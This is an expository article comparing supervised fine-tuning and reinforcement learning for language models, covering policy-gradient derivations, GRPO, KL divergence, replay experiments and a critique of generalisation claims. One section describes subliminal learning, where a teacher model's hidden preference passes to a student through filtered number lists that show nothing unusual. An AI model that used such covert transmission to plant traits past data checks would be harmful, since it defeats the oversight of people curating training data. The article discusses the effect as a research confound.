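# Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared on the same outputs: what on-policy sampling contributes

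## The training methods being compared

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are two common ways to further train a language model after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. SFT trains the model on a fixed set of example outputs to make it more likely to produce them. In RL, the model generates its own outputs, and a person, a program or a second model scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report that RL generalises better to unfamiliar problems than SFT and preserves more of the model's earlier abilities. A common explanation is that RL trains on outputs the model has just produced, but the content of the outputs usually differs between the two methods as well.

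In the arithmetic game Countdown, the player combines a list of whole numbers using the four basic operations, with each number used once, to reach a given total. From 3, 5 and 7, for instance, 3 × 7 + 5 makes 26. Suppose two copies of a small model are trained on this game. One trains on solutions from a much larger model. The other makes its own attempts, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training reinforces the right ones. If the second copy then does better on a new version of the game, the reason may be that it sampled fresh training outputs as it improved, or that it trained on different solutions, which were in its own wording and used methods it could already sometimes find. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the larger model and 10,000 training problems, but they measured forgetting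 (the loss of accuracy on other tasks) rather than generalisation.

A language model is a *policy*, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each possible output $y$ given a prompt $x$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A *target* is an output that the model is trained to make more likely. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores an output, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training is *on-policy* if the outputs it uses come from the model as it stands at that training step, and *off-policy* if they come from any other source, including people, other models, and earlier versions of the same model.

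### The two losses

SFT minimises the following loss over a dataset $D$ of prompts and targets:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

A model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in $y$, each given the tokens before it. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the targets.

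RL maximises the average reward of the model's own outputs, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. Here the parameters sit inside the sampling distribution, and one cannot simply differentiate the reward, which may come from a checker that returns a bare 0 or 1. The standard way round, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, uses the identity $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$. For one prompt:

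$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, so a handful of samples gives an estimate of it. Following that estimate uphill is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the general form as a loss that sits neatly beside the one for SFT:

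$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The gradient passes through the logarithm but not through the sampling. The weight $A(x,y)$, called the *advantage*, is the reward in plain REINFORCE and an adjusted reward in later algorithms.

SFT and RL both train on the log-probability of particular outputs, but they differ in where those outputs come from and how they are weighted. SFT takes its outputs from a fixed dataset and gives each a weight of 1. RL samples them from the current model and weights each by its score. An RL weight can be negative, in which case the update pushes down the log-probability of a wrong output, which SFT never does. Some methods have only some of these properties. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues include SimPO, an off-policy method that trains on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect outputs,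 so it pushes down wrong outputs without sampling from the current model.

### When REINFORCE is supervised fine-tuning

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no adjustment, most of the distance between the two losses disappears. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct outputs for prompt $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the current model produces one of them. Start from the policy gradient above. Every wrong output has reward 0 and drops out of the sum:

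$$\nabla J = \sum_{y \in C(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Now multiply and divide by $p(x)$. The fraction $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/p(x)$ is the probability of output $y$ *given that the output is correct*, so the sum becomes an average over correct outputs only:

$$\nabla J = p(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\ \text{correct})}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

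The expectation on the right is the SFT update on outputs sampled from the model, keeping only the correct ones. For a single prompt, then, 0/1 REINFORCE and SFT on the model's own correct outputs move the parameters in the same direction. Shenfeld and colleagues prove the same result for any non-negative reward.

The equivalence between REINFORCE and supervised fine-tuning holds for only one step, which matters for experiments. The update changes the policy slightly, so the existing outputs are samples from the previous policy. REINFORCE then samples new outputs from the updated model, while a supervised run that keeps training on the old ones is off-policy.

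The other condition is the factor $p(x)$, which affects how much each prompt counts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards maximises the average of $p(x)$ over prompts, while sampling until every prompt has a fixed number of correct outputs, then training on those, maximises the average of $\log p(x)$. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, the second method gives a problem that the model solves 5% of the time twenty times the weight that REINFORCE would, and a problem it solves 80% of the time 1.25 times the weight.

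Filtering need not have this effect. In their version of SFT on a model's own outputs, Chen and colleagues sample five outputs per problem and keep all the correct ones. A problem the model solves 80% of the time then supplies, on average, sixteen times as many targets as one it solves 5% of the time, which matches the weighting in REINFORCE. Keeping exactly one correct output per problem would change that weighting. The choice of how many correct outputs to keep can therefore give the supervised arm a different objective from the RL arm. How much this matters is unclear. Davis and Recht point out that all these objectives have the same solution when there is a single prompt, and that a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum would put all its probability on correct outputs under any of them. However, real runs use many prompts and stop well before the optimum.

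Davis and Recht also note that every method of this kind has nothing to reinforce when the model never produces a correct output for a prompt. A larger model's solutions don't have this limit and may use approaches that the small model would almost never sample. This is another way the two sets of solutions can differ in the Countdown case.

### What GRPO adds

Most of the recent comparisons use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes a weight for each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two outputs out of five are correct, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct output gets a weight of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five are correct or all five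 are wrong, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update.

On average, the update with negative weights has the same direction as the REINFORCE update. Subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0. The group mean also includes the output's own reward, but this only shrinks the expected update by a constant factor. Even under plain 0/1 REINFORCE, wrong outputs lose probability as a group because correct ones gain it. The subtraction makes the gradient estimate less noisy when the number of samples is small.

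This cancellation depends on sampling from the current model. On a fixed dataset, an objective with negative weights has no upper bound, because the log-probability of an unwanted output can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing the negative examples as a simple way to restore stability. Anyone training a second model on the recorded outputs of a GRPO run has to decide what to do with the wrong ones, and SFT on the correct ones alone will not reproduce the original updates.

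Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective when training on many prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues treat the switch from rewards to advantages as reducing noise without changing the expected direction of the update, but this is true only of the subtraction. Davis and Recht show that in the idealised case (large groups, exact averages) GRPO maximises the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p(x)}$, up to a constant. Compared with REINFORCE, this gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves: about 4.6 times the weight at success rates of 5% and 95%, against 2 times at 50%.

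GRPO can also include a penalty on the policy's distance from a reference model, usually the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04 and Chen and colleagues set it to 0.05, while Shenfeld and colleagues left the penalty out. Lambert reports that many RL runs for reasoning now omit it too. Two papers that compare "GRPO" with SFT may therefore be using different versions of GRPO.

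GRPO is also not always strictly on-policy. To save computation, developers often make several updates on one batch of outputs (one to four is common, according to Lambert). They correct for the model's drift with a ratio of new to old probabilities, and clip that ratio to keep each update small. Chen and colleagues avoided this drift by updating as soon as each batch was ready. Shenfeld and colleagues tried both one and two updates per batch.

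### Forward and reverse KL

Much of the literature describes the contrast between SFT and RL in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions that depends on which of them comes first. With $\pi^*$ as the distribution the model should match:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

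Suppose $\pi^*$ has two equal peaks far apart, and the model can only form a single hump. Forward KL averages over $\pi^*$, so it becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to one of the peaks. The best single hump under forward KL therefore stretches across both peaks and puts probability on the valley between them. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it becomes large when the model puts probability in the valley. A hump that matches one peak and ignores the other has a reverse KL of only $\log 2$, about 0.69. For this reason, forward KL is usually called *mode-covering* and reverse KL *mode-seeking*.

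The SFT loss equals the forward KL plus a constant. RL with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the starting model $\pi_0$ is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to a target $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Chen and colleagues write $\pi^*$ for the target in both methods, but the two targets need not be the same. In SFT, $\pi^*$ is the distribution that produced the data, such as the 70-billion-parameter model's distribution over solutions. In RL, it is the starting model with the probabilities of correct outputs scaled up. The familiar contrast between forward KL for SFT and reverse KL for RL therefore includes a difference in data as well as in direction.

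Chen and colleagues used a small simulation to test whether mode-seeking training, which minimizes reverse KL, causes forgetting by moving a model toward a new task and away from old knowledge. They represented the old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves and measured how much the model overlapped with each. A model with one peak forgot slightly more under reverse KL. By the time it had gained 0.9 of overlap with the new curve, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one, compared with 0.64 under forward KL. A model that started with two peaks forgot less under reverse KL, which moved the spare peak to the new curve and left the old peak largely intact, while forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are more like the two-peaked model.

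The simulation is useful for intuition but is weak evidence, because the data changed along with the direction of the divergence. The forward KL arm sampled only from the new peak, while the reverse KL arm sampled from the model, which included the old peak. The model trained with reverse KL also began to forget when Chen and colleagues moved the new peak further away.

With 0/1 rewards, each REINFORCE step is a forward-KL step towards the distribution of the model's own correct outputs, which makes it similar to an SFT step. Over a whole run, RL differs from ordinary SFT because this target distribution changes as the model does. Shenfeld and colleagues build on this to argue that on-policy training favours the correct policy closest to the starting one. If the target distribution were frozen at the start, training would be SFT on the starting model's correct outputs.

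### The methods by source, sampler and feedback

Chen and colleagues call that frozen version *Self-SFT*. It samples once from the starting model, keeps the correct outputs, and fine-tunes the model on them. *DeepSeekMath* calls the same procedure rejection sampling fine-tuning. *Iterative-SFT* samples again from the current model at the start of each round, which places it between Self-SFT and RL. RAFT and STaR are early forms of Iterative-SFT, although *B-STaR* (2024) describes STaR as retraining from scratch in each round instead of continuing from the latest model.

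*On-policy distillation* combines the sampling of RL with feedback from a teacher model. The student model generates the output, and the teacher, a stronger model, scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. This feedback is far more detailed than a single score for the whole output, and the student never trains on text generated by the teacher.

| Method | Source of the outputs | Sampler | Feedback |
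|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | Fixed before training | Weight 1 for every target, often after a filter for correctness |
| Self-SFT | The starting model | Starting model, once | Weight 1 if correct; wrong outputs discarded |
| Iterative-SFT | The model in training | Current model, at the start of each round | Weight 1 if correct; wrong outputs discarded |
| RL: 0/1 REINFORCE | The model in training | Current model, at each step | Weight 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
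| RL: GRPO | The model in training | Current model, at each step or every few steps | Score relative to the group; negative for below-average outputs |
| On-policy distillation | The student in training | Current student, at each step | Teacher's score for every token |

The usual comparison is between SFT on a stronger model's solutions and GRPO, which differ in all three columns. SFT and Self-SFT use outputs from different sources, but both sample them before training, so fresh sampling cannot explain a gap between the two. Iterative-SFT differs from Self-SFT in when the model samples, but the outputs also change, because a model that has trained for a round solves problems it used to fail and writes its solutions differently.

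## Deciding what the two training arms should share

Researchers can attribute a difference in results to sampling only if the two arms are otherwise similar. The table lists ways to match the arms, roughly from loosest to strictest.

| What the arms share | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Everything about the outputs, including how many are right |
| Final answers: the demonstrations end in the answers that the RL arm's checker accepts | How often the training outputs reach those answers |
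| Correctness rate | Which problems the correct outputs solve, and by what method |
| Length and style | The probability of each token under the model in training |
| Output distribution | The particular samples, and how often training repeats them |
| Token sequences | Their order and weights |
| Token sequences, order and weights, with the same starting parameters | Only rounding errors in the hardware |

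Shenfeld and colleagues gave both arms the same prompts, so neither arm had easier questions. An SFT dataset and an RL checker can also share an answer key, but the outputs each arm trains on may still differ greatly in quality. For example, only a fifth of the RL model's outputs might be correct, while every SFT demonstration ends in the right answer.

Discarding the wrong outputs makes both arms 100% correct, but the arms can still contain different mixes of problems. A small model's correct outputs come mostly from problems that are easy for it, while a larger model that nearly always succeeds supplies about the same number of solutions to each problem. The solutions can also differ. To make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 in Countdown, one output may give 3 × 7 + 5 immediately, while another may try four other combinations first. The SFT loss is a sum over tokens, so the longer output also contributes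 more to the update. Rewriting both sets of solutions in one format and at a similar length removes these visible differences.

### Equal content is not an equal distribution

Two sets of outputs can look alike to a reader and still train a model differently. *Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows this most clearly. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete every output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a student model on the remaining lists by SFT, without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

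A check for correctness, length or format would find nothing unusual in these lists, so the trait must be transmitted through the particular numbers the teacher generated. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers within the responses, and another group did so by paraphrasing. Rewriting one arm's outputs to match the other's style can therefore change what the model learns, even if the meaning stays the same.

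*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes subliminal learning as most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model, although it can occur between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Comparisons of SFT and RL often use outputs from a model closely related to the one being trained. In Self-SFT, for instance, the starting model itself generates the outputs.

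Subliminal learning is fragile, however, so it is evidence that hidden differences can matter, not that they usually do. Nief and colleagues trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small added matrix whose *rank* limits how complex the change can be. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of responses that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that subliminal learning is typically absent under full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. Hidden differences are a greater concern in a comparison that uses LoRA than in one that trains every weight.

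Drawing both arms' outputs from the same distribution deals with this problem on average, but each arm still gets its own finite sample. Nief and colleagues generated 10,000 examples per dataset and found that the random seed for data generation mattered much more than the training seed. A fixed dataset also stops matching the RL arm's outputs as RL changes the model.

### Why live sampling and replay give the same update

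Recording the outputs of one run and training a second model on them, known as *replay*, avoids these differences because both arms then see the same tokens. For SFT and for the policy-gradient methods in this comparison, one update has the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w_i$ is the weight on output $y_i$. The argument that live sampling and replay are equivalent has three premises:

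1. With the same training settings, an update depends only on the current parameters, the sequences and their weights. Many optimisers also keep running averages of earlier gradients, but these are equal if the earlier updates were equal.
2. The origin of a sequence does not appear in the formula. By the time training computes the gradient, a sampled output is a fixed string of tokens, and its score is a number.
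3. Both arms start from the same parameters.

Suppose one arm samples live and saves each batch with the weight on each output, while the other trains on the saved batches in the same order with the same weights. The first update is the same in both arms, so they have the same parameters when the second batch arrives. The second update is then also the same, and so is every later one. Sampling can therefore affect the trained model only through which outputs appear, when they appear, and how much weight each one gets.

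"Weight" here means everything that multiplies the gradient, including GRPO's ratio of new to old token probabilities, so a recording of a GRPO run has to include the old probabilities.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, make the same argument for training on preferences between pairs of outputs. When they tested it, the loss and other training statistics of the live and replayed runs agreed to about 0.1%, though they drifted apart slowly, which the researchers attribute to numerical randomness in the hardware. The final models performed similarly. The runs diverged drastically when one or two batches were missing, or when the software had split identical text into different tokens.

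The third premise is just as important. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari games. One agent in each pair played, and both learned from its games, with identical batches in the same order. The agents had the same architecture but different starting weights, and the one that only watched generally failed to learn to play well.

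### Source, timing and coverage

If sampling matters only through the data, the phrase "the effect of sampling itself" may seem empty, because no such effect remains once the two arms have the same data.

But the equivalence argument identifies how sampling acts without establishing how large its effect is. A drug that prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure still prevents strokes. Replay also needs a live run to copy. A developer who chooses a dataset in advance cannot know what the model would write at step 500, because that depends on the previous 499 updates. The useful question is which property of the live data produces the benefit, and there are three main candidates.

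*Source* is the person or model that produced the outputs. *Timing* is how much the model being trained changes between when an output is sampled and when it is used in an update, which is zero in strictly on-policy training. *Coverage* is which outputs appear over the whole run and how often each appears.

An experimenter can vary timing, coverage and source separately, at least approximately. Tang and colleagues shuffled the recorded batches of an RL run, which changes the timing but keeps the source and coverage. Removing all the Countdown solutions that begin with a multiplication changes the coverage. Training a model with different starting weights on the recording changes the source, because the outputs no longer come from the model in training, but keeps the outputs and their order the same. Ostrovski and colleagues used this last design with their Atari agents.

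In another version, they trained an agent, copied it, and froze one copy, which kept playing while the other learned from its games. The learning copy started with the trained agent's skill, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Both copies started with the same weights, so initialization cannot explain this decline. The data came from a fixed policy that rarely took any but its highest-valued actions. Coverage seems to be part of the explanation, because in the original design the watching agent did better relative to the playing agent when the playing agent took more random actions. Replacing 10–20% of the watching agent's training data with its own games also reduced the gap substantially, and replacing half eliminated it.

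These results may not carry over to language models. The Atari agents estimated the value of each action and usually took the one with the highest estimate, so a single overestimate of a rarely tried action could ruin their play. SFT and REINFORCE train probabilities directly, and raising the probability of one output lowers the total probability of the others. The design is still useful because it shows how to separate the effect of a model's own data from the effect of similar data.

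Most comparisons of SFT and RL change source, timing and coverage together. Even moving from Self-SFT to Iterative-SFT changes both timing and coverage.

### Equal learning rates can give unequal steps

Weight can separate two arms even when they reinforce the same answer. Suppose a policy gives the right answer, A, with probability $p = 0.2$. Let $z$ be the *logit* of A, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1 - p$, so the SFT step on A is proportional to 0.8. REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards takes exactly this step when the model samples A, and no step when it samples anything else. Its expected step is therefore smaller:

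$$\text{SFT: } 1-p = 0.8 \qquad\qquad \text{REINFORCE: } p(1-p) = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$$

With equal learning rates, an SFT step moves the logit five times as far as REINFORCE does on average. If the learning rate is 1, one SFT step raises the probability of A from 0.20 to about 0.36, while an average REINFORCE step raises it to about 0.23. REINFORCE has only taken a smaller step towards the same answer, but a researcher who stopped both arms here might conclude that it changes the model less because it samples on-policy.

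Multiplying the REINFORCE learning rate by five would equalise only the first step. The SFT step is $1/p$ times as large as the REINFORCE step, and this ratio falls to 2 when the model is right half the time and to about 1.1 when it is right 90% of the time. With very small steps, REINFORCE needs about three times as many steps as SFT to get from 20% to 50% accuracy, but only about 1.6 times as many to get from 20% to 90%. The apparent difference between the methods therefore depends on when training stops. The ratio also varies between prompts, so no single learning rate can correct for it.

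The choice of RL algorithm also affects the step size. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.4 here, so with large groups its expected step is 0.16/0.4 = 0.4, half the SFT step. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, remove much of a uniform difference in scale but keep the differences between prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced the problem by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method reached, instead of two runs at one learning rate.

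*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) derives the factor of $1/p$ in a more general form. It rewrites SFT as on-policy RL that rewards an output only if it matches the demonstration exactly, and weights each match by $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The paper identifies this weight, which becomes very large for unlikely demonstrations, as a key reason why SFT generalises less well than RL, but the derivation alone does not establish this. A demonstration with probability 0.001 would have a weight of 1,000, but the model would sample it only once in 1,000 attempts, so the two factors cancel. In ordinary SFT the demonstration has a weight of 1, and the step on the logit in the example above cannot exceed 1. The rewriting shows how the weight that SFT and REINFORCE give to likely and unlikely outputs differs, but experiments are needed to test whether that difference harms generalisation.

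### What information each arm receives

The two arms may also learn from different information. A demonstration shows one acceptable output, while a verifier, such as the Countdown checker, can score any output, including a solution that no demonstrator wrote. If only the RL arm has a verifier, its advantage may come mostly from the verifier's feedback rather than from on-policy sampling.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which both arms start with the same human preferences between pairs of outputs. The offline arm trains the policy directly on these pairs. The online arm first trains a reward model on them, then uses it to rank the policy's own outputs. Sampling cannot add information about human preferences here, because the reward model gets all its information about them from the original pairs. This follows from the data-processing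 inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its origin.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, including exact optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy. A related result holds for SPIN, which trains the model to prefer demonstrations to its own fresh outputs. In a simplified, linear version of SPIN, the fresh outputs contribute zero on average, so the expected update is the same as in SFT.

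In their experiments, however, the online arm did better. They trained models to summarise text, using the same settings in both arms and the same loss, DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the other. For the online arm, they drew 25 outputs per prompt from the policy and made a new pair from those with the highest and lowest reward model scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online arm's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

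Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. The online arm can learn a simple judge from limited data, then search only among the policies that do well by that judge. As this explanation predicts, its advantage shrank to about one point for two-word summaries, where writing is not much harder than judging. The advantage disappeared when summaries were scored by word overlap with a human-written summary. To judge by that score, a model would in effect have to know the human summary, and it could then write it out.

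The two arms had the same information but trained on different outputs. The human-labelled pairs came from a variety of policies, while the online pairs came from the policy at the start of that round of training. When Swamy and colleagues drew the offline pairs from the starting policy too, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, the gap disappeared, and one online round from that policy did about as well as offline training. But a further round, with samples from the model that offline training had produced, still raised the win rate, so the source of the pairs does not explain the whole advantage of online training.

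With a real verifier, each check of a new output can add information that was not in the original data, so two arms can share a checker and still learn different amounts from it. Self-SFT with five outputs per problem gets five verdicts on each problem. An RL run that returns to the same problem twenty times, with five outputs each time, gets a hundred. Replay can pass all hundred verdicts to the second model if the recording keeps the wrong outputs and their weights.

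## Judging the claim that supervised training memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

The claim that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises and reinforcement learning (RL) generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 ICML paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on a card game and a navigation task, then tested it with a changed rule or unfamiliar images. RL improved the model's performance in all six tests, while SFT reduced it. Both methods started from the same parameters and used the same amount of compute, but they trained on very different outputs.

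### The card game and the navigation task

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's value once and equals 24. During training the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the rule test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. With an ace, a 3, a king and a 6, for instance, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) is correct under the training rule and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 under the new one. The prompt states which rule applies. One version of the game describes the cards in text and another shows a picture of them. A separate visual test keeps the training rule but changes the suits from black to red.

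V-IRL is a navigation simulator that uses street views of real cities. The model follows written directions past landmarks, which it either reads about or spots in photographs. During training it names each turn by compass direction, such as "north" or "southwest". In the rule test it has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". For the visual test, it trains on routes in New York and then navigates 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

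Chu and colleagues first trained the model briefly with SFT on each task so that it would answer in the required format. They then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an RL algorithm similar to GRPO. PPO uses a second network to estimate how good an output is for its prompt, whereas GRPO uses a group of outputs.

During RL training, a verifier responded to each answer with a message, for example that the formula was incorrect. The model then tried again with its earlier answers and the verifier's messages in the prompt. It had up to five attempts in the card game and two in navigation.

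### Results on the changed tasks

| Test | Measure | Start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text cards, new card values | Hands solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Image cards, new card values | Hands solved | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Text navigation, new direction words | Steps correct | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Image navigation, new direction words | Steps correct | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
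| Image cards, red suits | Hands solved | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Image navigation, new cities | Routes completed | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

In three of the four rule tests, most of the final gap between the methods comes from the decline under SFT. In the fourth, the image card game, the decline is still larger than RL's gain. RL's gains on the card game are also small enough to be uncertain. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 234 test problems, and the text-card percentages in the table match 27 solved hands out of 234 at the start, 35 after RL and 8 after SFT. If the original test was the same size, the starting score has a standard error of about 2 points. Chance could easily produce RL's rise of eight hands, but is less likely to explain SFT's fall of nineteen. RL's improvement in all six tests is better evidence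 that it generalises than its gain on this one.

The visual tests show much larger gains for RL. On the 18 routes in new cities, the percentages correspond to 3 completed routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. This is strong evidence that RL helped, but a decline of one route is almost no evidence that SFT did harm.

The navigation figures for the new direction words count single steps, which can make RL look more successful than it was. With images, RL got 45% of steps right, but neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. The collapse to 1.3% under SFT may also exaggerate how much the model lost. The example routes all begin with a turn, and in training an episode ends when the model gets an action wrong twice. If the tests stopped the same way, a model that answered "north" instead of "left" at the first turn would never reach the "forward" steps, which are the same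 under both rules.

### What "memorise" means

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the capacity to generate "near-exact copies of training examples", but their tests measure how often the model succeeds after a change and don't compare its outputs with the training set. A model could fail these tests without copying anything. It might work out a new formula but still count the king as 10, or read the new rule correctly but be unable to calculate with 13, a number that never came up in training.

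Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested which of these happens. They reproduced the collapse with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved 71% of hands under the training rule and none when the face cards counted as 5 or as 7. They then stated a new rule in the prompt but marked the answers by the old one, and the model scored 68%. It could still play the game, but it ignored the changed instruction. Chu and colleagues show a similar failure in navigation, where a model trained for too long on compass directions answered "northwest" when the prompt offered only left and right.

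Ignoring the instruction explains only part of the failure. When Lin and colleagues kept the rule the same but included a number from 14 to 19 in each hand, the Llama model solved only 2% of the hands. The original rule test changes both the instruction and the range of numbers, so a model that followed the new rule perfectly could still have scored badly. Lin and colleagues' second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not fit the pattern either. It solved about a quarter of the hands when the face cards counted as 5 or 7, and only 1% when its answers were scored by the old rule instead of the one in the prompt.

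None of this rules out copying, because most test hands had probably appeared in training. A deck contains only 1,820 different four-card hands if suit and order are ignored, and Lin and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples drawn from the 800,000 that Chu and colleagues had released. The 68% score could therefore come from recalling stored formulas or from calculating new ones with the old values. Withholding some hands from training would help to separate these explanations. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues distinguish memorisation, which is whether the model exactly reproduces reasoning steps from the training data, from performance, which is whether its final answer is correct.

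Readers of the original paper often treat the two ideas as one. For example, Shin (2026), in a review also titled *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, uses "behavioral memorization" for both near-identical outputs and brittle behaviour under a new rule. The experiments support the claim about brittleness, but it is still unknown whether the SFT models were copying.

The test may also be flawed. In the example prompts that Chu and colleagues print for the new card values, the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 at the start but as 10 in the answer template further down. This may be only a mistake in the printed examples. If the test used the same wording, though, the model was given two contradictory rules, and training on the old rule would favour the wrong one.

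### Failed attempts and verifier messages

The main SFT runs trained on expert answers that were correct at the first attempt, with no failed attempts or verifier messages in the data. The RL runs trained on both. The card tests also allowed several attempts with messages in between, and counted a hand as solved if any attempt succeeded. Only the RL model had trained in this format. The scoring also favours a model that tries something different after a failure, since repeating a wrong formula gains nothing.

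An experiment on the text card game suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Chu and colleagues trained four RL models with the same compute but different limits on the number of verification steps:

| Verification steps allowed | Gain under the new card values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 points |
| 3 | 2.15 points |
| 5 | 2.99 points |
| 10 | 5.99 points |

All four models trained on their own outputs, so on-policy sampling alone cannot explain why ten steps gave twelve times the gain of one. Practice at revising wrong answers is a more likely reason. If the models also had different numbers of attempts in the test, the extra attempts could explain part of the difference. On a test of 234 hands, the gain with one step would be about one more hand solved.

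In the same experiment, RL with one verification step is the closest match to single-turn SFT, because its prompts contain no failed attempts to learn from. This version of RL barely changed performance under the new rule, while SFT lowered it by 8.1 points. The verification steps therefore seem to explain most of RL's improvement on this task, but not why SFT made the model worse.

Chu and colleagues also tested the data difference by running SFT on text-card examples whose prompts included errors and verifier messages, similar to the data in RL training. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they conclude that memorisation comes from the fundamental nature of SFT and not from its data. The result counts against the idea that SFT failed only because it had never seen a mistake. But the experiment changed only one property of the data, on one of the four task versions. The training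 rule was still the same in every example, and the examples were not the outputs of the RL run itself. Later reruns with other supervised data test the broader conclusion directly.

### Other differences between the two arms

The arms also differed in which answers they reinforced. Many hands have several correct formulas. SFT reinforces only the expert's, while RL lets the model keep using correct solutions it already tends to find. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is why RL recovers performance that SFT has lost. This is a difference in coverage and feedback, and it would remain even if the RL arm trained on recorded outputs.

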